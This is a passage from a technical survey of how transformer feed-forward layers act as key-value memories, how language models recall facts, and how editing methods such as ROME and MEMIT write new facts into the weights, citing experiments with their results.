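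Which vector counts as the key is also less clear. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) treats $k_i$ as the key and the Swish term as a gate that strengthens or weakens it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) puts the key inside the Swish and calls the other vector the gate. Either labelling fits the mathematics, because the cell responds to the two vectors jointly.

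### What activates the keys

The main evidence that trained cells hold recognisable patterns comes from an older language model with ReLU layers, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The model has 16 layers of 4,096 cells each, or 65,536 in total, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

The researchers sampled ten keys from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence (for "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared something like a last word, and semantic if they shared a topic or a kind of meaning.

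The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the texts fitted at least one pattern. A key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts that had no common wording but were all about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10. In a test on 1,600 keys, removing the last word of a text generally changed the key's coefficient more than removing the first, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

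One annotated key from layer 5 shows how loose a "pattern" can be. Most of its 25 texts end in "press", but some of these are about pressing a button, others about press conferences, and one about a wrestling move. Two of the 25 end in "switched".

These results show which texts activate a key most strongly, but not how it responds to other texts. On a typical text, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's cells had a positive coefficient, so an average cell is active on about that share of all texts. The 25 texts that activate it most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample of these. The students also had no random vectors to compare with the keys, which matters in light of later work.

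### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final state of the residual stream, and ranking the vocabulary by the result. If a key-value pair maps a pattern to its continuation, the top-ranked token should be the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the key.

In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the token that followed its key's top text. From layer 11 the agreement rose, to at most 3.5 per cent of cells. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, because the vocabulary has about 270,000 entries, so the upper-layer values clearly hold information about what follows their keys' patterns. Most cells still failed the test, but it is strict, since a value that favours a dozen plausible continuations would usually fail too. Of the 100 values with the most confident top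 token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next token in at least one of their key's top 50 texts. One value that favoured "part" matched in 92 per cent of its key's top texts, including one that ended "owing in large".

The test can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the failure in the lower layers. The values there may store something other than next words, such as information for later layers, or they may store next words in directions that the output matrix can't read.

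### Many cells at once

A feed-forward layer adds up hundreds of values, whereas a database lookup returns a single record. The sum can give the highest score to a token that no single value scores highest. Suppose one cell adds 3 to the logit of "tea" and 2 to "coffee", and another adds 3 to "soda" and 2 to "coffee". "Coffee" gets the largest total, 4, though neither cell raised its logit the most.

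Geva and colleagues found that a layer's top token usually differs from the top token of every one of its cells. Across 4,000 texts that the model hadn't seen in training, this happened in at least about 68 per cent of examples in every layer. When a cell did agree with the layer, the predicted word was a very common one like "the" in 60 per cent of cases, and the text so far was shorter than five tokens in 43 per cent. They suggest that single cells may store very common continuations directly, while other predictions require a combination of cells.

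The layer's output is then only one contribution to the stream. The stream's top token usually stayed the same after the feed-forward layer added its output, even though the layer's output alone had a different top token. When the stream's top token did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top token and more often changed to a third token. About a third of the model's final predictions were already the stream's top token in the first few layers.

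This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change any cell to see what happened. It supports describing keys as pattern detectors and many upper-layer values as hints about the next token, but not the idea that a fact is stored in a single cell and retrieved by the right question.

### Values that promote concepts

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the tokens a value promotes have something in common. The earlier test, whether a value predicts the exact next word, may have been the wrong one for most values.

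Their starting point is what adding one value does to the prediction. Let $e_w$ be the row of the output matrix for token $w$. Leaving out layer normalisation, adding $m_iv_i$ to the stream changes the probability of $w$ to

$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\,e_w\cdot v_i).$$

The cell multiplies each token's share by a factor. The dot product $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so the cell always ranks the vocabulary in the same order. The input determines only the coefficient, which sets how strongly that ranking affects the output.

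Graduate students looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2 small, searching for concepts that covered at least four of the 30. This time the study included a control, a set of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the values. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the tokens belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7 per cent for the random vectors, in which the students recognised only names. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. One GPT-2 value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Unlike the next-word agreement in the earlier study, these concepts appeared in lower layers as well as upper ones.

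The layer's total output was much harder to interpret than its parts. Excluding concepts that were just punctuation and common function words, only 19.7 per cent of its top tokens fitted a concept in the Wikipedia model, and 11.8 per cent in GPT-2.

Newer measurements suggest that feed-forward layers change the top-ranked token mainly by raising the scores of other tokens. The 2020 study had suggested that they might instead act as a veto, lowering the top token's score so that another could replace it. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten largest contributions in a layer gave a token an average score of 1.3 when it rose to the top for good. When a token lost the top place, its average score was still slightly positive, at 0.1, so it had mostly fallen behind because the layer raised other tokens more. In the Wikipedia model, both averages were close to zero, so the evidence there is weaker.

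Geva and colleagues also increased the coefficients of just ten values in GPT-2, chosen for what they promote, and toxic language in the model's output fell by almost half. The concepts people see in the values are therefore probably related to the values' effects on the output.

### Can any network be written this way?

The derivation at the start of this section does not depend on training or language. A layer with random weights also has keys and values, and so does any other network that multiplies by a matrix, applies a function to each number and multiplies by a second matrix.

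*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* takes the objection further. In that paper, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) show that even a single matrix $W$ is a key-value memory if gradient descent trained it. Each training step adds the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that produced it. With column vectors and a starting matrix $W_0$, the layer's response to a new input $x$ is

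$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_t (x_t\cdot x)\,e_t.$$

In this exact decomposition, the keys are all the inputs the layer received in training, and the values are the corrections it received for them. By this standard, the query and value matrices of an attention head are also key-value memories, and so is nearly everything else in the model. Irie and colleagues add that the decomposition isn't unique, since one can split the same matrix into other sets of keys and values.

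The objection holds against anyone who takes the formula as evidence, but it is weaker against treating the cells as units. In a purely linear layer, the cells could be replaced with mixtures of one another without changing any output, so no list of keys would be more real than another. The ReLU removes most of that freedom because it acts on each cell separately, so mixing the cells would change what the layer computes. The cells are therefore real parts of the network, but a cell may still have no single meaning, and we can find out whether it has one only by experiment.

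### How much a memory can hold

There is a theoretical reason to expect cells with several meanings. The previous section described weight matrices as sums of linked pairs, $W=\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a matrix that works with $d$ dimensions can hold many more than $d$ pairs, even though only $d$ keys can be exactly perpendicular. This holds when keys and values are random vectors and the memory only has to rank the right answer first.

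A rough calculation shows why. If the keys and values are random vectors of length 1, looking up $k_1$ gives the right value $v_1$ a score of about 1. Each of the other stored pairs contributes to a wrong answer's score a product of two dot products, each of size about $1/\sqrt d$, so the contribution is about $1/d$. With random signs, the contributions from $n$ pairs add up to about $\sqrt n/d$, which is 0.1 for 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 pairs. The highest of the 10,000 wrong scores might reach about 0.4, still well below 1. The matrix then holds almost ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions, with all the pairs sharing the same entries.

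*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) restates the formal result as the condition that the memory works when $d^2$ is much larger than $n(\log n)^4$. A $d$-by-$d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries, so apart from the logarithms, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer on an artificial fact-recall task. The logarithms aren't negligible at realistic sizes. For $d$ = 1,024 and $n$ = 1,000, $n(\log n)^4$ with natural logarithms is about 2.3 million, more than twice $d^2$. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the rough estimate above suggests that such a memory still works for $n$ far larger than the condition allows.

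These results support the view that feed-forward layers act as memories, but count against the idea that each cell stores one item. A model that has to store many associations should spread each one over many cells and use each cell for many associations, which is superposition in the weights. Using ReLU may add to this superposition. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a hypothesis from Zhong and colleagues that less precise matching leads unrelated facts to share a key. If two keys have match scores of 4 and 3, ReLU gives them coefficients in the ratio 4 to 3, while the exponential in a softmax gives a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, so ReLU separates the keys much less.

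### Cells compared with sparse autoencoders

If cells mix several meanings, there might be a better unit of analysis. Many researchers look for one with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder is similar, but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Researchers hope that each learned direction, or feature, has one meaning.

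Ye and colleagues tested the plain cells of five models. They compared the cells with ready-trained autoencoders for most of these models and with transcoders for two. For the clearest test they took 50 features of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One of the researchers, without knowing which method had produced a feature, read the ten texts that activated it most:

| Source of the features | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
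|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward cells | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Feed-forward cells, only the ten strongest counted per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

With one judge and 50 features per row, small differences are not meaningful. About 70 per cent of both the cells and the autoencoder features show no clear pattern. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that every key had a pattern, because that study needed a pattern to appear in only three of 25 texts and allowed a key to have several, while this judge required a clear pattern in the ten texts. A cell like the one that responds to "press" and "switched" could easily pass the older test and fail the newer one. The models in the two studies also differ a great deal.

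In an automatic test, a language model described a feature and then used the description to predict when the feature would be active. Trained cells scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but the cells of a transformer with *random* weights still scored 0.68. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap between trained and random cells was wider, at 0.75 to 0.66. Random keys probably do so well because any direction matches some tokens better than others, and "active on these tokens" is easy to describe. Some of the shallow patterns in the 2020 study might therefore have appeared without any learning. This is less likely for its semantic patterns, where the texts shared a topic but no words.

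The same comparison shows that a layer's output is spread across many cells. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active cells for each token, these accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24 per cent in the output of a Llama-3.1-8B layer. Explaining only the top few cells therefore leaves most of the layer's output unexplained.

Autoencoders don't settle what the right unit is. Only 5.7 per cent of the Gemma cells had a close counterpart among the transcoder's features, and 41 per cent didn't have even a loosely similar one. The transcoder may have split mixed cells into their real components. It may also have produced features that the layer doesn't use, and Ye and colleagues say their analysis can't fully distinguish these possibilities.

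### Writes that work against the answer

Another way to test the memory interpretation is to reduce a whole layer's output. If a feed-forward layer only supplied stored information, the model should get worse, or at best stay the same. In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by a number between 0 and 2 in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to retrieve information from a text of about 8,000 tokens. The question used the same words as the relevant sentence in the literal version of the task, and shared almost no words with it in the semantic version. Yang measured how far the right answer's logit exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

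Removing some layers reduced the margin, as expected. Other layers worked against the answer, so removing them increased the margin and doubling them reduced it. The final feed-forward layer worked against the answer in seven of eight combinations of model and test. Across all four models, 60 of 100 layers changed category between the literal and the semantic version, including changes into and out of a category for weak or mixed effects. By a stricter measure, 20 layers clearly helped in one version and hurt in the other.

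Yang reads this as evidence that the layers do more than store facts, and proposes that the final layer adds likely continuations learned in training, which compete with the answer in the text. But a key-value memory would have the same effect, because returning an answer stored in the weights makes it harder to retrieve a different one from the prompt. The change between versions is also consistent with a fixed store, since different inputs activate different memory cells. The experiment does show that what a feed-forward layer retrieves is not always useful for the task.

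The size of the effect also depends on the material. On questions about real documents, the final layer of the largest model no longer fitted the pattern, because removing it and doubling it both increased the margin. In a separate check on questions not used to choose the layers, halving the output of three harmful layers improved the margin by 3.01 on average, compared with 0.13 for randomly chosen layers. Yang didn't trace the effects to individual cells.

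### Building the memory on purpose

Several recent designs make the lookup an explicit part of the model. Yang mentions Memory Layers, which add trainable key-value modules, and PEER, which retrieves from a large number of very small networks. MemoryLLM, from Apple, is more useful as a test of the theory because it changes what an otherwise ordinary feed-forward layer can read. The layer receives only the original embedding of the current token, never the stream:

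$$X_{\ell+1}=X_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(X_\ell)+\mathrm{FF}_\ell(X_0).$$

Each layer then has only one output per token in the vocabulary. After training, one can compute all of these outputs once and look them up in a table instead of running the layer. Having one output per token also removes a difficulty that Jaiswal and colleagues see in the earlier studies. In those studies, a cell's input mixes everything the attention heads have added, and people have to guess from examples what the cell responds to. In a model with a billion parameters, the team found that similar tokens used similar cells, with recognisable groups for punctuation, personal names and places.

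They then halved the contribution of all the feed-forward layers in that model. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 70 per cent relative to its starting value, and accuracy on easy science questions fell by 39 per cent. On tests they class as reasoning, the losses ran from 1 to 11 per cent. These results fit the idea that feed-forward layers store learned knowledge, but the comparison is rough because the model had scored only 52 per cent on one of the reasoning tests to begin with, barely above chance for a test with two choices.

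With 737 million parameters and the same training, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 30.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 25.5 for a standard transformer (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The standard model's feed-forward layers must therefore use context in a valuable way that a table of tokens can't. A hybrid version put three eighths of the feed-forward parameters in a linear module that reads the stream and kept the rest as a table. At about a billion parameters, it came close to the standard model.

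## How stored facts are looked up, and what editing them shows

A feed-forward layer can help recall a fact without storing it, for example by recognising the name in the question. It can also store part of a fact while other layers store the rest, so that no single place in the model holds all of it. Much of the dispute about factual recall comes from treating evidence that a layer helps recall a fact as evidence that it stores the fact, or treating evidence that it stores the fact as evidence that the fact is stored in one place.

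### From a name to an answer

A model that has learned who owns Beats Music continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The prompt contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (being owned by), and the model has to supply the third part, the attribute. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this process in two older open models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

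1. At the last token of the subject, the early feed-forward layers add many pieces of information associated with Beats Music. The relation comes later in this prompt, so the model can't yet select the piece it will need.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to pick the attribute out of the subject's vector, and copy it.

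In the terms of the first section, the model uses its parametric memory to fill a record in contextual memory, then reads one item from that record.

To find out when information moves, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions. They blocked it across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information can bypass a block in a single layer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. This order of layers was the same when the relation came before the subject in the text.

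To see what the subject's vector contains, they then multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix at each layer, took the 50 top-ranked tokens and measured what share occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the subject's raw token embeddings. The top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Those for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the vector holds loose associations as well as facts.

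Setting the feed-forward outputs at that position to zero for ten consecutive early layers reduced the share in GPT-2 by about 88 per cent on average. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Removing ten layers' output is a blunt intervention, but the associations are mostly missing from the embeddings and attention adds few of them, so the early feed-forward weights are the most likely source. This is evidence that these weights store the associations, spread over many layers.

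For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's answer. In GPT-2, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2 per cent. The right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't just copying whatever was strongest there.

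Attention heads also seem to store some facts. For 30 per cent of the matches in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head's output-value weights linked a token of the subject directly to the attribute. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses raw token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads actually receive.

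### Answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up the Facts*, 2024) examined the last stage more closely and found less selection than the three-step account suggests. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it raised the logit of each candidate answer, and how much of that increase came from each token the head read.

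Some heads read almost only from the subject and promote things associated with it, whether or not those things are relevant to the prompt. One such head promotes "basketball" when it reads a basketball player's name, even if the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read almost only from the relation and promote many countries at once, without favouring the right one. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance didn't fall on average, so these heads don't depend on the subject. A third group reads from both the subject and the relation. The feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

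"Italy" scores highest because it is the only candidate that gets support from both the subject, the Colosseum, and the relation. "Rome" fits only the subject, and "Spain" fits only the relation. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

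On this account, there may be no moment when the model retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the heads that read from both places usually favour the right answer. The measurements cover only direct effects on the logits, which can mislead, as the erasure example in the second section showed. The dataset was also small and hand-written.

### Tracing a fact by damage and repair

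The idea that one can find a fact at a particular place in the network comes largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, is an interchange intervention with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

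Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered at most 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

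In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but kept the feed-forward outputs at the same token noisy. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring those from higher layers helped almost as much as before. The low-layer vectors evidently matter because later feed-forward layers process them. The same test with attention outputs showed no such difference between low and high layers.

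These results support the claim that middle feed-forward layers take part in recalling a fact when the model processes the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues inferred that these layers also store the fact, and tested this by trying to write a new fact into them.

### Writing a fact into the weights

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. The previous section treated each row of that matrix as the value of one cell. ROME treats the whole matrix as an associative memory, in which each key is the full list of the cells' coefficients for a given input. In this scheme, a fact can involve every cell in the layer, so no single cell stores it.

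Write $W$ for the second matrix, arranged so that it turns a column of coefficients $k$ into the layer's output $Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject. The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the coefficients at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$, an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
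3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$, while other keys return nearly the same outputs as before.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix. The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C=KK^\top$ measures how active the cells are, and which are active together, over that sample. The column vector $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired and the current output, divided by a number. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels that number and gives the desired output, $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column times a single row, so it reads one direction and writes one direction.

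The formula also gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*).$$

Suppose a layer has two cells, and the first is typically twice as active as the second over ordinary text, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let $k_*$ be (1, 1). The key (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of the full change, and the key (0, 1) receives four fifths. Without $C$, each would receive half. Including $C$ therefore shifts the edit away from cells that many other texts use.

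### How well the edits hold

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact from false statements that the model initially considered unlikely. For each edit, they checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one, first in the original wording and then in paraphrases. They also checked neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is correct and should stay more probable. These are percentages of successful cases for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 edits:

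| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighbours unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing individual "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, made the model give the new answer for many neighbours too. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the edit then didn't carry over to paraphrases. ROME did well on both, though the scores only measure whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. After ROME's edits, the new answer's probability was on average 98 percentage points higher than the old one's in the original wording and 63 points higher in the paraphrases.

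After ROME edited the model to place Pierre Curie in medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Human judges found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the inserted fact than text generated after limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects on average.

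ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each edit over several layers. Chughtai and colleagues mention that MEMIT scaled the approach to 10,000 facts.

This is strong evidence that a feed-forward matrix *can* hold a fact in a form that works across different wordings. It is less clear whether the original fact was in that matrix, because ROME searches for whatever vector $v_*$ produces the new answer. A strong enough vector might drown out the old answer without replacing it. Chughtai and colleagues cite a similar criticism by Thibodeau, that ROME may just be adding a "loud" fact.

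### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME works best at the layer where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if it works by editing the place where the fact is stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit layers in the range 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last.

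Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the success of individual edits. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because there is little variation for tracing to predict when nearly every edit succeeds. Much of the influence of layer choice may also come from the last layer, where edits work less well. But the conclusion was the same for paraphrases, neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods.

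They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. Switching to erasing a fact or strengthening a correct one made little difference. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost exactly what tracing measures. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

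Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one of them can override what the others contribute. This fits the additive stream and a conjecture in the original ROME paper that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only as averages over many facts, and the averages do agree. Hase and colleagues' result undermines the inference that a layer must have stored a fact if an edit there works, but it doesn't undermine the use of causal tracing to find which activations carry information about the answer.

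### Can a fact sit in a few neurons?

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Dai, Dong and colleagues, made the most specific claim about location, arguing that a fact could be traced to between two and five feed-forward neurons in BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. The method raises a neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal level and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. Neurons that score highly on many prompts for the same fact are its knowledge neurons. Suppressing them made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

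*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One neuron in BERT scored highly for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". The method therefore locates grammatical number just as precisely as it locates facts, though few people would count preferring "those" before a plural noun as knowledge of the world. Suppressing the neurons shifted probabilities but had little effect on which word the model chose.

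The small number of neurons also depends on the procedure. In the version that Niu and colleagues used, a neuron must score at least 20 per cent of the maximum on at least 70 per cent of the prompts. If this leaves too many neurons or too few, they adjust the 70 per cent threshold until between two and five remain, so even a fact spread over hundreds of neurons would yield a short list.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights hold complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar result by itself doesn't establish this, because one memory could hold both grammar and facts. It does show that finding a few influential neurons isn't evidence of a special store for facts.

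Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain a simple kind of successful recall neuron by neuron. Pythia-2.8b can identify whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, and a few early feed-forward layers turn this mixture into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Nanda and colleagues isolated a stack of five such layers that still gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

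Names make a good test because different people share first names or surnames. Adam Smith has little in common with Adam Driver or Will Smith, so a layer has to respond to the combination of first name and surname. The researchers didn't find the simpler parts they had hoped to break this step into, such as neurons that each detect a few athletes or intermediate vectors with a recognisable meaning. The lookup was spread across neurons and layers, and the layers depended on each other, since disrupting the connections between them damaged recall.

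They eventually recommended that researchers treat the early layers as a lookup table for whole names and study what later layers do with the result. There may be little more to explain, because nothing about the name Michael Jordan makes basketball more likely than baseball, and a network that memorises many such pairs doesn't need meaningful intermediate steps. But failing to find a structure doesn't prove there is none, and the study covered only one kind of fact in one model. Its evidence counts against the idea that each neuron stores one fact, but supports the claim that early feed-forward layers store facts.

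### What an edit leaves unchanged

The stronger argument of Niu and colleagues is that an edit often fails to change other facts that follow from it. Editing methods are usually tested on whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased. Niu and colleagues describe a harder test by Yao and colleagues, which checks the facts that follow. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should now say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods scored about 90 per cent on paraphrases but only about 50 per cent on the harder test.

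Niu and colleagues added two tests. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country Rome is the capital of. An edit about what treats a toothache should also apply when the question says "tooth pain" instead. They report that the editing method ROME fails both tests.

The reversed fact doesn't change because, under ROME's formula, the edit has a large effect only when a token's coefficients resemble $k_*$, the key for the Space Needle. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the" doesn't mention the Space Needle before the answer, so that key never occurs, and the layer returns roughly what it did before the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

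Ordinary training has the same limitation, known as the reversal curse. Models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation, though they describe their evidence as indirect. Training on "A is B" strengthens the steps that enrich A and extract B from it, and a model would need separate steps to get from B to A. Models also use different vectors for reading a word and for predicting it. If this explanation is right, the reversal failures reflect how models store facts in general rather than a defect of ROME.

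Implied facts are a different problem, because the edited subject does appear in the question. To answer "Boston", the model has to retrieve Harvard and then look up where Harvard is. The search for $v_*$ only requires the vector to make "Harvard" a likely answer, so later layers may not be able to use it to start another lookup. Unedited models also sometimes fail to combine facts in this way. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, found that models doing reasoning tasks sometimes took shortcuts instead of recalling the relevant stored facts, and that strengthening recall improved their reasoning.

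If knowing a capital means being able to use the fact in both directions and draw conclusions from it, these failures suggest that what ROME writes into the weights is not knowledge. The edits still store something, though, just as a table that returns "Ottawa" for Canada does even if it has no entry for Ottawa. They show that feed-forward layers can store one-way associations, but the tests count against calling these associations beliefs that the model applies wherever they are relevant.

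### Newer models

Most of these results come from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, and they don't all carry over to other designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families by intervening separately on attention and feed-forward modules. It confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that recall depended more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The paper describes this as a difference in where the associations are stored. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, it is safer to say that the modules differ in how much they take part in recall.

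Where transformers store facts is also an open question. Jia and colleagues describe two rival hypotheses, that transformers store knowledge mainly in feed-forward layers or mainly in attention. They also describe work by Yao and colleagues on "knowledge circuits", which places facts in the connections between components rather than in any one component. This third view fits the evidence from recall best, since Geva and colleagues found subject-attribute links in both feed-forward and attention layers.

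Jia and colleagues also report that Qiu and colleagues found that changing the keys of feed-forward layers generally works better than changing the values, although ROME changes the values. They also cite measurements by Lu and colleagues in which the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size, but models stored redundant facts inefficiently. One would expect this inefficiency if a model needs separate entries for a fact and its reverse.

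*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to construct feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts, without retraining the model. This shows that such layers can store facts, but not how trained models use theirs, and Dugan and colleagues say that the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear. Editing facts with ROME does not require a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different design.

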